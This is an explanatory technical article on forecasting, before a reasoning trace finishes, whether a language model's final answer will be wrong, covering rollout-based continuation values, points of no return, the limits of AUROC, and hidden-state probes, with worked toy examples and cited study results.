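# Predicting that a language model's reasoning will fail before it finishes, and when to act on the warning

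## What it means to predict a reasoning failure early

Predicting a reasoning failure early means trying to tell, while a language model is still writing out its work on a problem, whether its final answer will be wrong. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. According to OpenAI's programming guide *Reasoning models*, that working can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem, and the customer pays for those tokens even when the answer is wrong. A reliable warning partway through would let someone stop the attempt or start another.

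### A trace that goes wrong partway

Take a small invented problem. A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump takes out 15 litres a minute for 6 minutes, and then a tap adds 8 litres a minute for 10 minutes. How much water is in the tank? The answer is 230 litres. A model might write:

> The pump removes 15 × 6 = 90 litres. That leaves 240 − 90 = 160 litres. The tap adds 8 × 10 = 80 litres. The total is 160 + 80 = 240 litres.

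The whole passage is a *trace*, the reasoning a model writes in one attempt at a problem. A trace up to a given point is a *prefix*. The prefix that ends after the first sentence is sound. The second sentence contains a subtraction error (240 − 90 is 150), and the rest is correct arithmetic on the wrong number.

A mistake partway through a model's reasoning does not settle the outcome, because the model may still correct it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested this in a small model by inserting a sentence that announced an error and asserted a wrong answer at 90 points where the model had already reached the right one. The continuations still ended correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A false statement in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence, at least for that model, that the reasoning will fail.

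Other traces go wrong early and stay wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined a model's incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions about images. Before any reasoning, the correct option scored slightly higher on average than the wrong one (0.285 versus 0.268). By the first quarter of the trace, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed ahead to the end.

To produce each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of processing stages called layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prefix can lead to different endings. A new continuation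 sampled from a prefix is called a *rollout*.

### The forecasting problem

Let Y be the *outcome label* of a trace, 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s(t) be the problem together with the prefix up to time t. The quantity to forecast is the risk

r(t) = P(Y = 0 | s(t)),

the probability that the trace will end wrong given everything written so far. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define its complement, 1 − r(t), and give it a concrete meaning: it is the share of successes one would see after completing the same prefix many times over. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, call this complement the *continuation value* and estimate it in just that way, by counting correct rollouts. Suppose that 19 of 20 rollouts from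 the first sentence of the tank trace reach 230, and that only 6 of 20 do so from the second. The estimated risk has then risen from 0.05 to 0.70. It can fall again if the model catches its mistake, so a good forecast need not move in one direction.

Twenty rollouts take roughly as much compute as twenty more attempts, which defeats the purpose of a low-compute warning. A live monitor instead computes a *warning signal* from the prefix and uses it to estimate r(t). *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) states the rule that makes this estimate a forecast, which is that at time t the monitor may use only what it has observed up to t and what it learned beforehand from other problems. This rule is easy to break by accident. Many experiments report accuracy at, say, 50% of the trace, but a trace's halfway point is unknown until the trace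 ends.

A monitor may also have too little information. Subhnil and colleagues note that a predictor trained on outcome labels recovers the true continuation value only if its input keeps all the information in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome.

To decide when to act on the forecast, the operator sets a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the estimated risk reaches it. The right threshold depends on how much harm early and late alarms would cause, so two operators with the same forecast may reasonably act at different times.

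### Checking, stopping and forecasting

Checking a finished answer is easier than predicting a failure, because the checker has the whole trace. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same passage until it hits its token limit. A monitor can classify the finished response, detect the loop while it is running, or warn before it begins. Only a warning leaves time to prevent the loop. One of the rules the paper tests flags responses that hit the token limit. It classifies finished responses almost perfectly but can't provide a warning, because it fires only after the loop has used all the available tokens.

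The goal of early stopping is to detect when a model has already found the right answer, so that it doesn't waste tokens on further reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a small classifier to predict whether each intermediate answer in a trace was correct. Stopping once the classifier was confident in an answer saved up to 24% of the tokens without loss of accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds the earliest possible stopping point by cutting a trace after every utterance, appending a phrase that makes the model answer immediately, and recording the first cut that yields the correct answer.

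Both methods concern the answer the model would give now, whereas a forecast concerns the answer it will give if it continues, and the two can differ. After one sentence, the tank trace contains no answer but is on course to reach the right one. A model can also have the right answer and then lose it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* collected 379 prefixes at which a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had the right answer, and sampled four new continuations from each. In 12 cases, the original trace had ended with a wrong answer. Only 47.9% of the new continuations from those 12 prefixes kept the right answer, against 98.0% for the rest. The 47.9% comes from just 48 continuations, though an earlier run with eight per prefix gave 50.0%. A forecaster would want to identify these 12 prefixes, from which the model kept the right answer only about half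 the time, but an early-stopping rule would treat all 379 alike.

### Where a monitor can read a signal

Warning signals come from four sources, which require different levels of access to the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of related methods, distinguishes black-box access, which provides only the text; grey-box access, which typically adds token probabilities; and white-box access, which exposes the model's internal workings.

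| Source of the signal | What the monitor reads | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | The wording and order of the reasoning, such as self-corrections or repeated checks | The raw trace (black-box) |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for the next token, often condensed into *token entropy*, which is high when they are spread out | The probabilities as well (grey-box) |
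| Hidden states | The vectors at chosen layers and tokens, usually through a *probe*, a small classifier trained on them to predict the outcome label | The model's weights, or a host that returns its hidden states (white-box) |
| Attribution | Estimates of how much each part of the problem or the earlier reasoning influenced what comes next | Usually the weights, to obtain attention patterns or gradients (white-box) |

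Attention patterns show how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) groups methods that use them with methods that read hidden states. Gradients measure how the output would change if an input changed slightly, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also counts them as white-box information.

Access to a model's internal states can improve the forecast, though sometimes only slightly. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict, before the model wrote any tokens, whether its reasoning would succeed. The probes were right 60% to 76.4% of the time on sets of mathematics problems balanced so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. BERT, an older text classifier given only the text of the prompt,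 was 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points less accurate.

Outsiders cannot get even the raw reasoning text of the strongest commercial models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, says that customers receive at most a summary written by a different model. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models too, although its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to expose it for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Token probabilities are no easier to obtain. *Reasoning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing software, notes that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not provide them on request. The developers can read all four signals. Public research has mostly had to rely on open models of about 1 to 72 billion parameters, usually tested on mathematics,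 and its results may not carry over to the larger systems.

### Ten traces by hand

A toy example is enough to compute the four measures that recur throughout this literature. In it, a monitor scores the risk of failure for each of ten invented traces once, at token 300, on a scale from 0 to 1. A real monitor might score every token.

| Trace | Risk score at token 300 | Final answer | Length in tokens |
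|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | wrong | 1,000 |
| B | 0.80 | wrong | 800 |
| C | 0.70 | right | 900 |
| D | 0.60 | wrong | 1,200 |
| E | 0.30 | right | 700 |
| F | 0.25 | right | 600 |
| G | 0.20 | wrong | 1,100 |
| H | 0.10 | right | 500 |
| I | 0.10 | right | 650 |
| J | 0.05 | right | 400 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failing trace has a higher score than a randomly chosen succeeding one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six successes, D outranks five (all but C), and G outranks three, so 6 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

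At a threshold of 0.50, the monitor flags A, B, C and D, which catches three of the four failures. C is a *false alarm*, a warning on a trace that would have succeeded, and the false-alarm rate is one in six. If the operator aborts every flagged trace, five of the six traces that would have succeeded still finish. That share, 83%, is the *success recall*.

*Lead time* is how much of the trace remains when the alarm first fires. It is 700 tokens for A, 500 for B and 900 for D, with a median of 700. Studies measure lead time in different units and to different end points. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) counts the sentences between the first flag and the final answer. On logic puzzles, its text-based monitor flagged 80.2% of the wrong traces from Llama3-8B, with a median lead of 23 sentences. For the larger Llama3-70B, it flagged 35.7%, with a median lead of zero.

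*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The four flagged traces have an average score of 0.75, and three of them failed. The other six average 0.17, and one of them failed. The monitor is well calibrated on this crude two-group check.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Suppose a second monitor produced the same ten scores, but at the last token of each trace. Its AUROC would still be 0.83, but its lead time would be zero. De Negri and colleagues found that real monitors can also have nearly equal AUROCs but different lead times. On the open model Apertus-8B, their token-limit rule had an AUROC of 0.9990 for repetition loops and a probe had 0.9994. The probe's first alarm came before the loop in 66% of the cases it flagged, while the rule's first alarm never did. The usual evaluation does not capture this difference because it scores a response by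 its highest-scoring token, wherever that token lies. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. The confidence a model stated at its final step separated failures from successes with a mean AUROC of 0.85, but uncertainty early in the run did not predict failure.

AUROC also does not reflect the scale of the scores, which affects when a fixed threshold triggers a warning. If every score in the table were halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.50 would never trigger a warning. Raghu and colleagues point out that AUROC cannot distinguish well-scaled probabilities from overconfident ones.

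Nor does it depend on how common failure is, which largely decides whether anyone will go on heeding the alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

(catch rate × failure rate) / (catch rate × failure rate + false-alarm rate × success rate).

In the toy example, 40% of traces fail and three in four alarms are correct. If the same monitor were used on a model that fails 5% of the time, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, about one in five alarms would be correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports similar figures for its own detector. At a 10% false-alarm rate, 25% of alerts are correct when 5% of runs fail, and 6% are correct when 1% of runs fail.

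Hospitals faced this problem earlier, with scores meant to warn that a patient is deteriorating. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) compares two illustrative scores. The one with an AUROC of 0.93 catches 85% of deteriorations but produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, about one in nine of them correct. The one with an AUROC of 0.88 catches 70% and produces six alerts a day per 100 patients, about one in three of them correct. A ward might well prefer the second score because it produces fewer false alarms.

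A high AUROC may also reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the content of the trace. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that reads only the first four tokens of reasoning. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B, the main model tested, solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, knowing only whether a problem was easy or hard would give an AUROC of about 0.77, so much of the probe's score is available without reading the trace. The probe does detect more than this difference in difficulty, since it still scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones.

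Even a monitor that passes these tests can do harm when someone acts on its warnings. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work on a critic that predicted failures well on recorded runs. In use, the critic lowered the success rate because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

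## Defining failure and finding when it becomes irreversible

Before choosing a signal, the builder of a monitor has to decide which event it will predict. This is usually a wrong final answer, but some studies count a trace as failed when it runs out of tokens, when it reaches its first invalid step, or when the model can no longer recover. These events can occur far apart in a single trace, so a monitor that predicts one well may give no useful warning of another.

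### Wrong answers, unfinished traces and invalid steps

Labeling a trace as failed when its final answer is wrong takes the least work, because it requires only one comparison with a reference answer, but that comparison can be wrong. Subhnil and colleagues found that their automatic grader had rejected correct answers, such as "true" where the reference answer was "yes". About a tenth of the traces it marked wrong from their smaller model ended in an answer it could not parse. A bigger drawback is that a single label for the whole trace doesn't show where the reasoning failed or whether another attempt would have worked.

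A trace can also fail by never reaching an answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 56.5% of the problems and got 96.5% of those right. On the other 43.5%, it was still reasoning at the limit, and its accuracy was 11.5%. The gap was wider on the 30 problems from the 2025 competition, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model finished 11 of them and got them all right, but got none of the 19 unfinished ones right. For this model, running out of tokens is a close proxy for a wrong answer, and a builder can label it without an answer key.

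However, the label depends on the settings. The researchers made the model take the most probable token every time, which its developer advises against because it can cause repetition. A higher limit might also have let some of the unfinished traces finish. When the researchers ran the same 200 problems again, the model finished 62.0% of them, so at least 11 had changed label, even though taking the most probable token should make a run repeatable.

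Combining wrong and unfinished traces into one label can also hide differences between them. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared traces of the same length on the same task from an 8-billion-parameter model working on logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks. Traces in which the model derived something its earlier results did not permit had 2.9 times the odds of ending wrong and 1.8 times the odds of running out of tokens. Traces in which it kept deriving results from a hypothesis it had already rejected had 0.66 times the odds of ending wrong but 1.42 times the odds of running out of tokens. A monitor trained on the combined label could not learn these opposite associations separately.

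Labelling the first invalid step requires judging every step. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split traces at blank lines and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to label each segment as valid or invalid, with people checking the labels. They recorded a failure onset wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one, so a trace could have more than one onset.

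Many failures have no obvious first error. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of one weak model's failures contained a false equation that the researchers could locate, and about half of those had it in the first step. A judge can catch other kinds of error, such as a misread condition, but may catch them late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first visible inconsistency may be a consequence of an earlier mistake. A model can also recover after an error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 69.5% of agent runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task; the rest did.

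### Continuation value and the point of no return

Let V_t be the continuation value after t steps of a trace, the chance that a rollout from that prefix ends correctly. It measures what the model can still achieve, even if the prefix contains errors. The *rollout rate*, the share of K sampled rollouts that end correctly, estimates V_t. This estimator is older than the work on early warning. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) traces it to methods such as Math-Shepherd, which used it to label steps automatically for training models that score reasoning.

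A single low value does not show that a trace is lost, because the model may catch its mistake a few steps later. Subhnil and colleagues therefore look ahead along the same trace. Their *best reachable value* is

V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t,

the highest continuation value at step t or any later step. It can only stay level or fall as the trace goes on. The *unrecoverable step* is the first step at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. They chose 0.1 because they used at most 16 rollouts per prefix, and one success in 16 is a rate of 0.0625. A single lucky rollout out of 16 is therefore not enough to make a prefix count as recoverable.

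Here is an invented trace of ten steps that ends in a wrong answer, with 16 rollouts from each of six prefixes.

| Prefix ends at step | Correct rollouts out of 16 | Rollout rate | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (problem only) | 10 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rate is as low at step 4 as at step 8, but the model partly recovers by step 6, so the best reachable value at step 4 is still 0.38. No such recovery follows step 8, so that is the unrecoverable step, at a relative depth of 0.8. A rule that picked the first step with the lowest rate would choose step 10 instead. On real traces, Subhnil and colleagues found that the two rules agreed only 12.5% to 15.4% of the time.

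The best reachable value is a label available only in hindsight, because a monitor at step 4 has no access to step 6. Subhnil and colleagues prove that no function of the prefix can recover the value exactly unless the prefix already determines it. A monitor can still estimate the value's average.

Wrong traces fall into three types under the same rule. In a *capability gap*, the best reachable value is 0.1 or less before the model has written anything. In a *near miss*, it stays above 0.1 at every prefix, including the last. All other wrong traces become unrecoverable partway, like the one in the table. That trace would have been a near miss if three rollouts at step 10 had been correct instead of none.

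Subhnil and colleagues applied this rule to every wrong trace that two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) produced on about 36,000 hard math problems.

| Type of wrong trace | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Unrecoverable partway | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Near miss | 5.2% | 8.6% |

In more than half of the failures, then, rollouts gave no sign that the model could have reached the right answer, even from the start. A warning on such a trace can save tokens, but resampling the same model is unlikely to produce a right answer. The timing of a warning matters most for the 38% to 39% of wrong traces in which the model could still have reached the right answer until some point.

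"Out of reach" here means out of reach of plain resampling. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tried several remedies on 1,423 cases in which a small open model had failed a problem at least once. Retrying was enough in 43% of the cases. In another 37%, retrying was not enough but changing the sampling helped, for example by mixing in the token probabilities of an earlier version of the model. Nothing they tried fixed the remaining 20%. Some capability gaps may therefore be fixable with a remedy other than resampling.

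### The cost and noise of rollout labels

Rollout labels take far more compute than generating the traces they describe. Subhnil and colleagues used steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled at least eight rollouts, each up to 4,096 tokens long, at about 60% of the steps. At those settings, a 16,000-token trace could need 192 rollouts and nearly 800,000 tokens, about 50 times its own length. Denser sampling takes even more. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, taking 200 samples at every token for one model and at every sentence for the other.

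A search can reduce the number of prefixes tested. Subhnil and colleagues simulated one that checks every second step and then repeatedly halves the interval in which recovery was lost. It used 6.6 prefixes per trace and came within two steps of the full label 80.4% of the time. That percentage overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the label.

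Sampling noise is hard to avoid because the error of a rollout rate shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. Near a true value of 0.1, Subhnil and colleagues calculate a standard deviation of 0.099 with eight rollouts and 0.073 with 16, which is about as large as the threshold. If one continuation in five from a prefix would succeed, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time, and the prefix will wrongly appear unrecoverable. The researchers labelled 815 traces twice, using different numbers of rollouts. Of the traces that the smaller set of rollouts had marked as becoming unrecoverable partway through, 84 changed type, mostly to capability gaps.

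Bigelow and colleagues reduced the noise by pooling samples from neighbouring positions, which made five samples per position about as accurate as 25. But pooling gave slightly worse estimates than the raw counts around the largest sudden shifts, where someone looking for an unrecoverable step most needs precision.

Some prefixes have an intermediate chance of success. Bulut took 148 prefixes from which one to three of four rollouts had succeeded and doubled the number of rollouts. In 55 cases, three to five of the eight succeeded, so even with the extra sampling these prefixes did not clearly lead to either success or failure. A binary label would discard information about their chances.

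The token cap on rollouts adds an error that more samples cannot remove. Bulut had Ministral-3, a 3-billion-parameter model, attempt a set of problems from scratch under different caps. It solved none with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Under a low cap, a prefix can look like a breakthrough just because the remaining work now fits. Subhnil and colleagues stopped their rollouts at 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000. Some of their capability gaps may therefore be problems that the model could solve with more tokens.

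### How much time lies between the first error and the last chance

Zhu and colleagues found that errors begin early in a reasoning trace, and Subhnil and colleagues found that traces become unrecoverable late. The two studies measured different events and used different models and problems.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Subhnil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An invalid segment follows a valid one | The best reachable value falls to 0.1 or less |
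| Basis for the label | Gemini 3 Pro's judgement, with human checks | Rollouts from the model itself |
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B |
| Problems | AMC and AIME competitions | Hard problems from DeepMath-103k and MATH |
| Position in the trace | Over 85% of onsets in the first 30% | Median depth of 0.70 (4B) and 0.75 (8B) |

At face value, these figures leave about 40% of the trace between a typical first error and the point where the model no longer has a realistic chance of recovering. If this interval is real, a warning could help most during it, because the model has made an error but can still correct it. But neither study measured both events on the same traces, and there are reasons to think the gap is shorter or less common than it appears.

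One reason is that Zhu and colleagues measure position relative to the length of the whole trace, and their wrong traces continued long after the first error. An error in segment 20 comes two-thirds of the way through a trace of 30 segments, but only a fifth of the way through one of 100.

The 4,096-token cap may also push Subhnil and colleagues' median later. If a trace starts out recoverable but goes irretrievably wrong early on, and none of its early rollouts finishes within the cap, there will be no evidence that it was ever recoverable. It will count as a capability gap and drop out of the median.

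Besides, most failures may have no such interval. Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before the error, and in just over 20% of failed traces at least one reached the right answer. In the rest, none did, even though the judge had found nothing wrong up to that point. Their model was small and the problems were hard for it, so it probably lacked the ability to solve many of these.

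In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that early errors do lasting damage. They sampled 64 traces per problem on 60 AIME problems and defined the first step as everything before the model first wrote "Alternatively". They cut the trace there, made the model answer at once, and called the step correct if the answer was right. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was about 40% lower after an incorrect first step. The drop was 43% on the problems the model found hardest and 33% on the easiest, so difficulty alone does not explain it. However, the test also counts a sound but unfinished first step as incorrect.

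To test whether a wrong start causes failure, Liao and colleagues gave models either a nearly complete correct solution as the first step or the same solution with the answer changed by 1 or 10. The change cut final accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found that inserting a false statement after the model had reached the right answer made almost no difference. An early error may be harder to undo because the trace contains no correct result to return to. Even so, the models recovered from the altered start in more than a quarter of cases.

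Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring both events on the same traces, in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. They studied models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems and had another model, given the correct answers, mark the earliest wrong commitment in each trace, such as an unjustified assumption that restricts everything after it. Of these commitments, 44.4% came in the first fifth of the trace. For three of the models, rollouts restarted at the predicted wrong commitment succeeded 13.9% to 17.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 6.7% to 10.4% for rollouts from later passages in which the model was already questioning or checking its work.

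These averages suggest a narrower interval than the comparison between Zhu and Subhnil. The chance of success was already low at the commitment and soon fell close to 0.1, the level at which Subhnil and colleagues call a trace unrecoverable. The averages could still include some traces with a good chance of recovery and many with none. In a subset of the traces, the model's later chance of recovery was higher when the wrong commitment came early, at about 16% to 20% for commitments in the first fifth of the trace and 10% to 11% for those in the last.

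## Warnings from the model's hidden states

Rollouts can show how likely a trace is to recover, but they take too much compute for live use. Probes on hidden states add almost no compute, because the model already computes those states to choose its next token. A probe needs only a few thousand multiplications to estimate the risk of failure from one hidden state. Researchers have built such probes for many open models and report AUROCs from about 0.6 to above 0.95. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the probes predicted, when they read the trace and how the researchers tested them.

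### How to build a probe

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Have the model attempt a set of problems, and save its traces.
2. Label each trace right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a reference answer.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the prompt or the 50th token of the reasoning, and record the hidden state there for every trace.
4. Standardise the vectors. For each number in them, subtract its average over the training traces and divide by its standard deviation, so that numbers on a large scale do not dominate.
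5. Fit a classifier that turns the standardised vector into a probability of failure.
6. Test the classifier on problems that played no part in training it.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at later positions to see how accuracy changes as the trace grows.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write it as

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

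where h is the standardised hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose h had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights 0.8 and −1.0 and b = −0.4. Then w · h + b = 0.96 + 0.50 − 0.40 = 1.06, and the estimated risk is 0.74.

Training looks for the w and b that minimise the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖² / (2C),

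where N is the number of training traces and yᵢ is 1 if trace i was wrong and 0 if it was right. (This reverses the outcome label Y, because p is a risk.) The first term punishes confident mistakes. A risk of 0.74 adds about 0.3 to the sum if the trace fails and about 1.4 if it succeeds. The second term discourages large weights, and a smaller C discourages them more.

This penalty matters because a hidden state usually contains far more numbers than there are training traces. Oladri and colleagues had 3,584 numbers per vector and only 200 traces. With that many weights to adjust, an unpenalised probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones. David also compressed each vector to at most 128 numbers before fitting the probe, keeping the directions in which the training vectors varied most.

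No single layer reliably gives the best predictions. Oladri and colleagues got their strongest signal from layer 20 of 28 and almost none from the last few layers. Across Yuan and colleagues' nine models, the best layer ranged from 25% to 96% of the way through the network. *ChainSearch* (2026) criticises Zhang and colleagues for reading only the last layer. But trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the result unless the layer is chosen on different problems from those used in the final test. Afzal and colleagues appear to have chosen layers by their accuracy on the test problems. Their smallest advantage over a text classifier was 1.6 percentage points, and choosing layers this way may account for part of it, since the sampling error on 1,000 test problems is about 1.5 points.

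All hidden states from a given problem must go in either the training set or the test set, because states from the same trace closely resemble one another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides the problems into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, attributes inflated scores in an earlier paper on the same model partly to a random split that put examples built from the same question in both sets.

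Pooling all positions in a trace creates another shortcut. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to detect wrong steps in answers to medical questions. The share of wrong steps rose from 8.9% in the first fifth of a trace to 46.0% in the last, and a probe distinguished early steps from late ones with an AUROC of about 0.96. An error probe could therefore do quite well just by detecting a step's position in the trace. Comparing traces at the same position removes this shortcut.

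### Forecasts before and during the trace

Afzal and colleagues first made their forecast from the last token of the prompt, the earliest possible point. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers, instead of logistic regression, on 10,000 problems and tested it on 1,000 for each combination of two models and three problem sets. They then repeated the test at every tenth of the trace. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

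| Model and problems | Before writing | 10% | 50% | 90% | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0% | 51.5% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | 76.4% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese school maths | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad | 71.8% | 71.7% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
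| Mistral-7B, Chinese school maths | 67.1% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

Reading the first 90% of the trace improved on the forecast made before the trace began by at most 5.7 points. The largest jump, from 67.4% to 80.2%, came in the last tenth, where the model gives its answer and little is left to forecast. The traces were also capped at 512 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

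Classifying the text sometimes worked better than probing the hidden states. On Mistral's algebra traces, the text classifier BERT beat the probe at every checkpoint from 60% to 90%. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's wrong traces often suggested that the question was faulty, and BERT may have detected this.

Zhang and colleagues predicted whether the next intermediate answer would be right, rather than how the trace would end. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they trained a probe on 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 3,380 intermediate answers from 491 others. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when applied to the hidden state at the answer itself. Separate probes trained and tested on GSM8K's grade-school word problems and on a set of logic puzzles scored 0.82 and 0.67.

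They then applied the probe at earlier points between the previous answer and the next. On MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way to the next answer, 69% at the halfway point, 74% at 95% of the way and 79% at the answer itself. These percentages are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers in the training set were right, so a rule that always predicted "right" would probably have done nearly as well as the best probe. The AUROC is better evidence that the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones. *ChainSearch* adds that MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect answers the models had memorised.

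David's probe also used the last layer, averaging the hidden states of the four most recent tokens. Its AUROC started at 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning and stayed around 0.8 past token 100.

The failure labels in this experiment may partly reflect its 512-token cap. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 were unfinished at the cap, and the reported solve rates imply about 620 wrong answers. If most of the unfinished traces were counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting which problems would need more than 512 tokens. That prediction could still be useful, but a higher cap would turn some of those failures into successes.

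### Where an AUROC of 0.95 comes from

Yuan and colleagues report the highest numbers in this group. They trained a logistic probe on 100 MATH problems, with one trace per problem, and read the last token of the finished trace. Five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B, and a test on 200 other problems gave 0.956. Both figures measure how well the probe checks completed traces, not how well it predicts failure before they finish.

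Other models varied widely.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, 200 other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | not reported |
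| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | not reported |

The smallest model's score dropped from 0.918 to 0.724, which shows how misleading a cross-validated score on 100 problems can be, especially when the same score was also used to choose the layer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models have lower scores because their errors are less systematic and so harder to separate with a linear probe.

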